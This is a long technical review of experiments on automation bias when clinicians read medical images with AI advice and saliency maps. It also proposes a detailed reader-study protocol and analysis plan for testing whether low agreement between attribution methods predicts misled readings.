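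*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) isolated the harm by having each radiologist read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans, half of which had at least one false mark. The table shows how they judged the places the software had wrongly marked. Each group of three readers made 30 judgements with AI and 30 without.

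| Experience of reader | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with AI | Follow-up MRI advised, without AI | Follow-up MRI advised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers, residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, changed their judgements significantly. They also gained the most from the software when it was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

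The two studies conflict on whether experience fully protects a reader. Kim and colleagues had only three very experienced readers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The tasks also differ. A neuroradiologist can follow the artery and see that a marked spot is just a loop, but BI-RADS categories are a matter of degree, and nothing on the mammogram rules out a neighbouring category. If this difference explains the conflict, advice misleads experts most when they cannot determine the answer from the image, as may happen when a faint rim of air lies beside a chest drain.

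Experts may also act on advice they do not believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. False flags would be common. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and that software detects 91.2% of these and correctly clears 83.5% of the other patients. On those figures, only about one in ten flagged patients has an aneurysm.

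Neither experiment covered cases in which the software misses a disease, the most dangerous error for a classifier that relies on chest drains. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Without prompts, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% with prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a warning system should also check outputs that report no disease, for which software often displays no map.

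### Boxes on chest radiographs

An explanation might help readers notice wrong advice or make it more convincing. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) summarises an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. Of the 220 US physicians who took part, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was wrong for two radiographs, chosen at random, and right for the other six.

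One group saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the radiograph that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a global explanation, an example radiograph of the suggested disease for comparison. The table shows how often physicians gave the correct diagnosis.

| Advice | With a box | With an example radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

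The box gave a statistically significant advantage when the advice was right. It was a slight disadvantage when the advice was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 429 of the 1,735 readings had wrong advice, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

The boxes also made physicians faster. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box, compared with 23 seconds on advice with an example. Prinster and colleagues combined speed and agreement into a measure they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification". Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians did not rate advice with a box as significantly more useful, so asking their opinion would not have revealed the effect.

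Wrong advice can make physicians miss a pneumothorax. Two of the eight patients had one, and physicians diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings (95%) when the advice was correct. When they were wrongly advised that the patient had pneumonia in a lower lobe, they diagnosed the pneumothorax in only 26 of 115 readings (23%).

Accuracy after wrong advice varied much more between patients than between kinds of explanation. It was 14% for a patient with a broken rib, where the wrong diagnosis was a lung nodule, and 53% for a patient with pneumonia, where the wrong diagnosis was congestion of the blood vessels in the lungs. The broken rib was hard to identify even with correct advice, when physicians got it right only 54% of the time. If low-agreement images also tend to be hard to read, clinicians could make more errors on them for that reason alone.

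Radiologists, not an AI model, wrote the advice and drew the boxes, so the boxes could look plausible, but there was no model for them to be faithful to. The boxes were much neater than a typical Grad-CAM map, and the radiologists drew them more precisely when the stated confidence was higher. That confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, so physicians could not use it to tell right advice from wrong. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show what a box adds to advice given with no explanation.

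### Maps that revealed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians to reject advice from deliberately biased models. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions, including chest radiographs, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

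Each clinician first read two cases without AI, and accuracy on these cases, 73.0%, was the baseline. Six more cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction. The table shows the change from baseline accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
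|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have prevented none of the harm, or more than half of it. Even with a 7.2-point reduction, clinicians would have done worse with a biased model and a heatmap than with no AI.

These maps should have been easy to recognise as wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is not a sign of any of the three diseases, and it does not overlap them the way a drain can overlap a pneumothorax. If clinicians accept advice when the map highlights bone, they would probably also accept it when the map highlights a drain in the right part of the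 chest. Radiologists might do better, because they know more than hospital physicians about what a chest radiograph should show, but the experiment did not test them.

The result also poses a problem for the hypothesis. According to link 1, sound attribution methods should agree when a model relies on one isolated feature. If the methods had all highlighted the bone, agreement would have been high on the cases that misled clinicians, and a warning based on low agreement would have missed them. Jabbour and colleagues did not compare attribution methods, so whether this happened is unknown.

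### What a map adds to the answer

A clinician who sees a heatmap usually sees the AI's answer too, so to measure the map's effect, researchers have to compare readings made with both to readings made with the answer alone.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, did this with a real model and SmoothGrad, one of the gradient-based methods described earlier. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The neurosurgeons graded each scan without help, then with the model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. In a preprint of the study, Jin and Fatehi say they chose SmoothGrad from 16 attribution methods because it did best on computational tests of faithfulness.

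The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The model's accuracy was 88.0%, so the aided neurosurgeons did about as well as the model alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), reports that 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the map were changes for the worse.

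By a rough estimate from these figures, the maps seem to have changed only about 2% of readings. A gain of 0.8 points in 875 readings is a net gain of seven correct answers. If 69% of changes were for the better and 31% for the worse, about 18 changes would produce that gain. However, the neurosurgeons saw each map only after they had given an answer with the prediction in view, and they might have paid more attention to a map that came first.

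Showing the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis did not help in a study of radiographers, who take X-ray images and in some hospitals also interpret them. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant was given three arm or hand examinations from a set of 21 and looked for abnormalities without help, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

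| AI diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell slightly after readers saw the heatmap and slightly further after they saw the diagnosis, though neither drop was statistically significant. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, a significant drop, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers at both steps.

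This study is weak evidence about clinical work because many participants used a mobile phone, and their accuracy without AI was 52%, hardly better than guessing. But it separates the effect of the map from the effect of the AI's answer, and the benefit came from the answer.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger test of wrong advice, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. As in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, the researchers designed these explanations by hand, so bad attribution methods cannot be why the explanations failed to help.

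In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they always read the images without maps first, so part of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time. The comparison also gives no separate figure for images the model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the maps protect radiologists from the model's errors.

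When the advice is right, an explanation seems to help more if it marks the disease well. Boxes drawn by radiologists beat example radiographs by 7.5 points. Heatmaps from real models added 1.5 points to the standard model's advice in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons. These comparisons differ in too many ways to prove that marking the disease well makes the difference, but it is plausible, because a box around a pneumonia helps a reader find it, while a coarse or misplaced heatmap may not. None of these experiments has shown that a saliency map protects clinicians from wrong advice.

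### Well-liked explanations and safe ones

Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI output on medical images. Of these, 37 included saliency maps or related methods. The table's counts include only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect | Mixed, no or negative effect |
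|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust in the AI | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The safety row matters most for link 2 and has by far the fewest studies. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and they were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest AI output.

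Higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because an explanation that makes clinicians trust right and wrong outputs equally will harm them whenever the output is wrong, even though it helps them otherwise. Clinicians' own reports are not a reliable check either. When 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output, they often overestimated how well they understood it.

The evidence is poor. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They could not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and a count of positive studies does not show how large the effects were. Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished, which would make the counts too favourable.

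One of the eight better studies took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps on chest radiographs of patients who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Maps that sway readers in an experiment may have less effect, good or bad, on a busy shift if clinicians ignore the software.

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare possibilities. Both positive results on safety came from such designs. One gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases. The largest study in favour of these methods had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. Being able to compare images is evidently not enough, because Prinster and colleagues used example radiographs that also allowed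 comparison, with poor results. Physicians who saw them did clearly worse than those who saw boxes when the advice was right, and any advantage they had when it was wrong could have been due to chance.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, studied both ratings and errors. Their 33 participants, five of them medical students, compared eight kinds of explanation for chest radiographs: heatmaps, boxes, written reports, chatbots and four combinations of these. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated heatmaps 2.73 for how understandable they were, lower than the 3.24 they gave to no explanation. They also thought heatmaps would slow them down.

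For each kind of explanation, participants saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Overall, half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, so an explanation that clinicians dislike may still mislead them. Even with the highest-rated explanation, a box with a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

This is the most direct evidence that heatmaps might be worse than other explanations, but it is weak. The study included only one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so a difficult image could have produced the same result as a bad explanation. Only about four of the participants worked in radiology, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference in false diagnoses.

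### No study sorted its cases by agreement

As of December 2026, no published reader study appears to have sorted its cases by how well saliency maps from different methods agreed. Ud Din and colleagues grouped the outcomes they found under six headings, none of which was agreement between maps. Several of the studies showed clinicians maps from more than one method, mainly to find out which they preferred. One compared five kinds of map with dermatologists' judgement, which measures plausibility.

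There is no direct evidence for or against link 2. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, including experts, but not whether it misleads them more often when the maps disagree. Some of the experiments did not collect the data needed to count misled readings. Prinster and colleagues, for example, recorded only the final diagnosis, not what physicians thought before they saw the advice.

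Researchers could reanalyse the data from Jin and colleagues, who had a real model, 16 candidate methods and 35 readers' answers before and after the AI prediction. They could compute an agreement score for each of the 25 scans and check whether the neurosurgeons who switched to a wrong answer did so mostly on scans with low agreement. The boxes of Prinster and colleagues can't be used for this, because there is no model from which to compute other maps.

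That analysis would take little work, but it could only be exploratory. If the model was wrong on those scans as often as on others, it made about three errors. The 35 neurosurgeons would provide about a hundred readings of wrong predictions, but all on the same three scans, so low agreement might explain the result no better than anything else those scans had in common. The data of Jabbour and colleagues may be more useful, because half of their AI predictions came from biased models and far more clinicians took part. However, their clinicians did not answer before seeing the AI prediction on those cases, so the analysis could compare error rates but not identify the individual readings in which the prediction misled a clinician.

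## Designing a reader study of low-agreement cases

A test of link 2 has to show that wrong AI output changes clinicians' answers more often when the maps disagree. It also has to rule out the explanation that those images are harder to read.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), offers the nearest thing to a standard design. It is non-binding guidance for studies of software that marks suspicious places on an image. It excludes software that offers a diagnosis, so it may not formally apply to a pneumothorax classifier, but studies of the two kinds of software share most of their design problems.

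### The endpoint and its control

The primary endpoint is the misled reading. To count one, researchers need two answers from the same reader about the same image, one before the AI output appears and one after. The question should be a plain yes or no, such as whether the radiograph shows a pneumothorax, followed by a rating of certainty. The FDA also recommends taking sensitivity and specificity from explicit decisions rather than from ratings. For each group of readings, the misled rate is

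$$M = \frac{\text{readings correct at first and wrong afterwards}}{\text{readings correct at first}}.$$

Some of these changes would have happened without AI. If a reader has probability $p$ of reading an image correctly each time, and the two readings are independent, a fraction $1-p$ of initially correct readings will be wrong the second time. That is 5% for an image readers usually get right ($p = 0.95$) and 30% for a harder one ($p = 0.7$). Readers who look again straight away tend to repeat their first answer, so the real figures will be lower, but hard images will still produce more reversals.

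In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 of the 307 cancers they had found the first time, and found 16 they had previously missed. Nobody read the mammograms a second time without AI, so we cannot tell how many of the 39 misses the AI caused.

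Readers sometimes change a correct reading on a second look even without AI output, so the study needs a control arm in which they look again, for about as long, without it. If 30 of 200 correct readings become wrong after a wrong AI output, and 12 of 200 become wrong after a second look alone, the excess is 9 percentage points. Researchers need this control separately for low-agreement and high-agreement images, because the rate of changes without AI output may differ between the two groups.

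The reader must also give the first answer before learning which arm the image is in. Otherwise a reader who expects help may try less hard on the first answer, and the readings that count as initially correct will differ between the arms.

For a device submission, the FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUROC, as part of the primary analysis. Such a summary measures overall performance, so it can obscure the harm this study is designed to detect. If software corrects 20 readings in 100 but turns 10 correct readings into errors, overall accuracy still rises by 10 percentage points. The AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and the number of corrected readings should therefore be secondary endpoints.

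### Four arms

| Arm | What the reader sees at the second look | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The radiograph again | Ordinary changes of mind |
| Output only | The AI's answer | Compared with no AI, the effect of the answer |
| Output and map | The answer and one saliency map | Compared with output only, the effect of the map |
| Output, map and warning | The same, with a warning if agreement is low | Compared with output and map, the effect of the warning |

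Each arm includes correct and incorrect outputs, both with high and low agreement, which makes 16 combinations across all arms. The study needs correct outputs, even though they rarely mislead readers, because without them readers would learn to reject every output. Correct outputs also show whether the warning leads readers to reject good advice.

If the same readers used software with and without warnings, they might take a missing warning as a sign that the maps agreed. Randomly assigning each reader to one version is safer. All readers then work in the first two arms. Half also see plain maps, and the other half also see maps with warnings where agreement is low. The comparison between the two versions is less precise because it involves different people.

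Half of the low-agreement flags in the study are correct and half are false, so a warning doesn't indicate whether a flag is correct. In a hospital, the warning's value depends on how often low-agreement flags are false. Suppose the warning lowers the rate of wrong final answers from 30% to 20% on false flags but raises it from 5% to 9% on correct ones. If 60 of every 100 flags with a warning are false, the warning prevents 6 errors and causes 1.6. If only 20 are false, it prevents 2 and causes 3.2.

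### Low agreement comes with the case

Researchers can randomly assign readers to study arms, but they cannot randomize agreement because it depends on the image and the model. Low-agreement images may have smaller lesions, more tubes or poorer exposure, and any of these could make a reader easier to sway.

A reader's initial doubt can affect how often they change an answer. In the mammography study, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted how often readers withdrew a suspicion once AI was available. There were two reading positions, one of them shared by two radiologists. In one position, readers withdrew 30% of the suspicions they had rated 3 on a five-point scale, and in the other they withdrew 48%. They withdrew only seven of all the suspicions rated 4 or 5. If readers give low-agreement images more doubtful ratings, they will change more answers on those images even if the maps have no influence.

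If difficulty explained the whole effect, a hospital could get the same warning more cheaply from the margin or from the reader's own uncertainty.

### Matching the cases

The simplest remedy is to pair each low-agreement image with a high-agreement image that has the same finding, a similar margin and equal difficulty. The classifier must also be wrong in the same direction on both images, because accepting its false alarm is a different error from overlooking a disease it missed.

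Matching cases by finding matters because a difference between findings can otherwise look like an effect of the maps, as it probably did when Chapagai and colleagues pooled their flags across findings. A study of one finding avoids this problem, but its conclusion is narrower.

To measure difficulty, a separate group of pilot readers interprets every candidate image without AI. Each image's score is the percentage of these readers who get it right, which is a noisy measure when the group is small. With ten pilot readers, an image that 70% of radiologists get right will score 50% or less, or 90% or more, about three times in ten.

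Noise in the pilot scores also leaves a difference between groups matched on those scores. Suppose that readers are right on 60% of low-agreement candidates and 80% of high-agreement ones, and that 60% of the variation in pilot scores within each group reflects real differences between images. If a low-agreement image scored 70%, chance probably raised its score a little, and its expected true score is 66%. If a high-agreement image scored 70%, chance probably lowered its score, and its expected true score is 74%. Matching these two images therefore leaves an expected gap of 8 points. More pilot readers would reduce the gap, and the first answers in the main study can be used to estimate how much of it remains.

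Researchers should not match on everything they can measure. If every low-agreement image with a chest drain has a high-agreement partner with one, the study cannot detect harm that arises because drains lower agreement. It is better to record drains, lesion size and the map's overlap with the disease, and examine them separately.

Suitable images may be scarce. The external test sets of Chapagai and colleagues had so few pneumothoraces that a study of chest drains would probably have to use their 940 NIH radiographs labelled as showing pneumothorax, and check those labels first.

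### Comparing what the map adds

Even well-matched images can differ in ways nobody measured. A second remedy is to have different readers see the same image in different arms, so that the image serves as its own control. Researchers then compare the effect of adding the map in the two groups:

$$D = (M_{\text{map, low}} - M_{\text{output, low}}) - (M_{\text{map, high}} - M_{\text{output, high}}).$$

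The invented figures below are misled rates for wrong outputs, with ordinary reversals in the first column.

| Agreement | No AI | Output only | Output and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| Low | 10% | 22% | 30% |

Readers who saw the map were misled almost twice as often on low-agreement images as on high-agreement ones, a gap of 14 points. Six of those points were present without any AI, and the AI's answer added 2. The map added the remaining 6, which is $D$, because it raised the rate by 8 points on low-agreement images and by 2 on high-agreement ones.

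This comparison removes differences in the ordinary reversal rate, but a reader who is unsure may also be more easily influenced by a map, whether or not other methods would agree with it. The comparison therefore works best on matched images. Even if $D$ is zero, low agreement could still be a useful warning, because it could mark images on which the AI's answer alone is unusually persuasive.

### Adding or removing the drain

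The third remedy comes closest to assigning agreement at random. An editor makes a second version of a radiograph, removing the chest drain and leaving everything else, including any disease, unchanged. If agreement is low with the drain and high without it, researchers can show each version to a different half of the readers, so that no reader sees both.

The AI's answer has to be the same for both versions, or the comparison will mix a change in agreement with a change in advice. For example, a film with no pneumothorax may have a fold of skin that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. If either the fold or the drain is enough for the network to report a pneumothorax, it will wrongly flag both versions, and the drain is an ambiguous shortcut feature. Researchers should count such pairs before they recruit anyone, because there may be few.

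A drain also affects the radiologist, who may be readier to see air knowing that another doctor has already found something to treat. The no-AI arm must therefore include both versions of the image, with and without the drain, to measure that effect separately. A third version, with the drain on the other side of the chest, would show whether the drain's closeness to the suspicious area matters.

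Editing can leave traces that alter the maps or attract the reader's eye. One precaution is to process both versions, for example by removing the drain from each and then putting it back in one. Radiologists outside the study should check that the disease looks the same in both versions and that they cannot pick out the edited films.

### Which map to show

Readers in the map arm see only one map, so they cannot see that other methods disagree with it. Disagreement can affect their readings only through how that map looks or through the warning. The researchers should fix the method, colours and transparency in advance. If someone picks the most convincing map for each image, the results will depend on that person's taste.

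Grad-CAM is a natural choice for a convolutional network because it is the method radiologists are most likely to have seen. It would be a poor choice for the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained, because the hottest point of that network's Grad-CAM map never fell inside the radiologist's box on NIH radiographs with a pneumothorax, so readers might learn to ignore such maps.

A useful extension would be to randomize the type of saliency map as well. For the same low-agreement image and the same answer, some readers would see a Grad-CAM map that highlights the drain, and others would see an expected gradients map that highlights the supposed air. If the type of map changes how many readers are misled on low-agreement images but not on high-agreement ones, readers' errors on low-agreement images depend on a technical choice that clinicians never see.

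### Deciding what is correct

The FDA states that clinicians who set the reference standard, the benchmark for whether the disease is present, should not also be readers in the study. In later draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, it asks for procedures to hide the software's output from the people who set the standard, and to hide the standard from the people who interpret the output. In this study, the panel that sets the standard should not see the saliency maps or the agreement scores either.

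For pneumothorax, a CT scan taken soon after the radiograph is more sensitive than a second opinion on the radiograph. But patients who have a CT are often sicker, and CT can show air that no one could see on the radiograph. A reader who answers "no" in such a case has read the image correctly even though the patient has a pneumothorax. A sensible compromise is to give a panel of three radiologists the CT, the notes and later radiographs, and have them record separately whether air was present and whether it was visible on the original radiograph. Researchers should keep the images on which the panel disagreed and report them as a group, since dropping them would remove many of the difficult cases.

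### Too many errors and too much disease

False flags with low agreement are rare in ordinary work, so the study has to collect them deliberately. The FDA allows researchers to add diseased or difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. Because this study has to choose cases that way, it can compare arms, but its raw totals are weak evidence of the software's average benefit or harm in a hospital.

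An unusual mix of cases also changes how people read. Half of the women in the mammography study had cancer.

| Readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how common cancer was, but they think the radiologists gradually noticed and became more willing to call an image abnormal. Prevalence may not be the only cause, because the original radiologists also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, and their decisions affected real patients. When using AI, the study's radiologists moved towards the software's balance of sensitivity and specificity.

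A drop in readers' specificity would distort the primary endpoint. A false flag can mislead only a reader who first gave the correct answer, "no disease". If specificity falls from 98% to 67%, a third of the readings of disease-free images are already wrong before the flag appears. The remaining readings come from the clearest images or the most confident readers, so the misled rate could come out too low.

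Adding ordinary negative images brings the mix closer to clinical work, though it lengthens the study. Researchers can tell readers, without giving numbers, that disease and software errors may be more or less common than usual. They should also compare readers' responses early and late in each session, since readers who notice many errors may stop trusting the software.

Researchers can estimate harm in practice by weighting the results by how often each type of case occurs. If false flags make up 2% of all outputs and the excess misled rate on them is 12 percentage points, the software causes about 2.4 extra errors per 1,000 readings, assuming that readers are initially correct on nearly all of the falsely flagged images.

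### One session or two

In a sequential design, the reader answers without AI and sees the AI's output immediately afterwards. In a cross-over design, each reader interprets the image without AI in one session and with it in another. The FDA associates the sequential design with software that acts as a second reader, and the cross-over design with software whose output is available throughout the reading.

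The sequential design suits this endpoint because readers give their two answers minutes apart, so day-to-day variation adds little noise. Its weaknesses, according to the FDA, are that readers get extra time for a second look and may hold back in their first answer. The no-AI arm controls for the extra time and discourages holding back, because readers never know whether they will get AI help.

The design may still underestimate the harm from software that shows its output from the start. Readers who have already committed to an answer may defend it, while those who see the heatmap first may never form an independent view. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) note that the mode of use can affect how researchers analyse performance. A smaller cross-over study could check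 whether the result holds when the output appears from the start.

Separate sessions need a washout, a gap long enough for readers to forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and says a longer gap may be advisable. Readers may remember striking images for longer, so researchers should ask them at the end whether they recognised any.

The order of sessions must also vary. In the mammography study, radiologists read all 758 examinations without AI before reading them with it. Average reading time for the two reads fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI, but the radiologists had already practised on the same examinations. Showing half of the examinations with AI in the first session would have cancelled out the effect of practice.

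For the sequential design, researchers divide the images into three similar sets and each group of readers into three subgroups, then rotate the arms evenly across them in a Latin square.

| Readers | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | No AI | Output only | Output and map |
| Subgroup 2 | Output only | Output and map | No AI |
| Subgroup 3 | Output and map | No AI | Output only |

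Readers with the other version of the software follow the same rotation but see warnings in the map arm. Each reader sees the three sets mixed together in a different random order.

### Readers and viewing conditions

The readers should resemble the people who will use the software. If emergency physicians will act on its flags at night, a study of chest radiologists can't show how often it misleads them. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how well experience protects readers from being misled, so researchers should recruit both trainees and specialists and assign each group to the study arms separately. Readers should come from several hospitals and should not know the hypothesis. In the mammogram study, two of the three radiologists who read the images were also authors.

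Each reader should assess a subset of the images twice without AI, at least four weeks apart, to show how often they disagree with their own earlier reading. The immediate second look cannot measure this variability over time.

Readers need diagnostic monitors, the usual zoom and contrast tools, and the clinical details they would have at work. Practice images should come from outside the test set and include both right and wrong outputs, so that practice doesn't lead readers to trust or distrust the software. Even then, readers know that no patient depends on their answers. Brady and colleagues suggest that fatigue and staff shortages may strengthen automation bias, so the software may look safer in a quiet study room than it is on a night shift.

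### Registration, reporting and debriefing

Before the first reading, the researchers should register the hypotheses, the endpoint, the agreement score and its cut-offs, the list of images and the analysis plan.

Several checklists cover what to publish. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older standard for diagnostic tests, including who the intended users are and how much expertise they need. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) lists 44 items, among them the explanation method, an analysis of wrongly classified cases, and how much the people who set the reference standard disagreed with one another and with their own repeated judgements. For randomised trials, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence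 Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, points to the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI standards, which cover the software version and how people interact with it.

Following these standards does not guarantee a sound study. One research team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* but left the spaces for sample size, registration number and study protocol blank.

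US regulators are beginning to pay closer attention to how people and software perform together. According to the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, reader studies usually provide the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images. The FDA also warns in the draft that models can learn shortcuts. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made finishing this guidance a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

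After the last reading, researchers should ask readers what they thought the study was about, whether they noticed edited images and how they understood the warning. Asking earlier would make them suspicious. The researchers should then reveal which outputs were wrong and which images they had altered, so that nobody returns to work with a false idea of how reliable such software is.

### An example protocol

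This protocol tests false flags for pneumothorax. The image numbers are illustrative, and the number of readers should come from a simulation based on pilot data.

1. Choose a classifier and attribution methods that have passed the checks on that classifier. Define low agreement as the lowest quarter of flagged development scans and high agreement as the highest quarter.
2. Have a panel of three radiologists, who see no AI output, set the reference standard.
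3. Ask at least ten pilot readers to interpret the candidate images without AI.
4. Select 144 flagged radiographs, 36 for each combination of right or wrong output and low or high agreement. Match them on pilot difficulty, margin and view.
5. Add 96 unflagged radiographs, including nine missed pneumothoraces, which appear without a map or warning.
6. Prepare 24 edited pairs for a secondary experiment. Each reader sees one version from each pair.
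7. Register the protocol, image list and analysis.
8. Recruit trainees, radiologists and emergency physicians from several hospitals, in multiples of six within each profession and level of experience. Assign each at random to one version of the software and one subgroup of the rotation.
9. Train readers on separate images.
10. Show each image without AI and record a yes-or-no answer and a certainty rating. Lock the answer, reveal the arm, and record both again after a second look of similar length.
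11. Repeat 24 images without AI at least four weeks later.
12. Debrief the readers.

The primary analysis compares the excess misled rate in low- and high-agreement cases, using false flags shown with a map and no warning. The secondary analyses cover $D$, the effect of the warning on right and wrong flags, the edited pairs, and the usual measures of accuracy.

### Design faults and the false results they produce

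| Fault | False result |
|---|---|
| No arm in which readers look again without AI | Ordinary changes of mind count as harm from the software |
| Low-agreement images are harder | Disagreement seems to mislead readers when difficulty does |
| Several findings pooled | A difference between nodules and enlarged hearts looks like an effect of agreement |
| Readers know the arm before the first answer | Weak first answers exaggerate the benefit of AI |
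| Session without AI always first | Practice looks like an effect of AI |
| Washout too short | Readers repeat remembered answers, and AI seems to have little influence |
| Readers help to set the reference standard | Readers look more accurate and harder to mislead than they are |
| Only wrong outputs included | Readers learn to reject advice, and the warning seems to have no cost |
| The drain's effect on readers left unmeasured in edited pairs | A change in clinical suspicion looks like an effect of the map |
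| Cut-off for low agreement chosen after the readings | A chance pattern looks like support for link 2 |

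## Analysing the results when readers differ

A study in which 16 readers each interpret 40 images produces 640 readings, but they are not independent. A skin fold in one image may mislead most of the readers. An analysis that treats those errors as independent will overstate the evidence for low agreement.

### Four sources of variation

Readings can differ for four reasons:

- **Reader.** Some people change their answers more readily than others on every image.
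- **Case.** Some images mislead almost everyone.
- **Reader by case.** An image misleads one reader in particular, who may have missed something similar the week before.
- **Repeat reading.** The same reader gives a different answer to the same image on another day.

If $R$ readers each read the same $C$ cases once, the variance of the overall misled rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader × case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{RC}.$$

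Adding readers reduces every term except the one for cases. The last two sources share a term because researchers cannot separate them with a single reading of each image. Hillis and Schartz (2018) point out in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that, without repeat readings, researchers can only put an upper limit on the variation within a reader.

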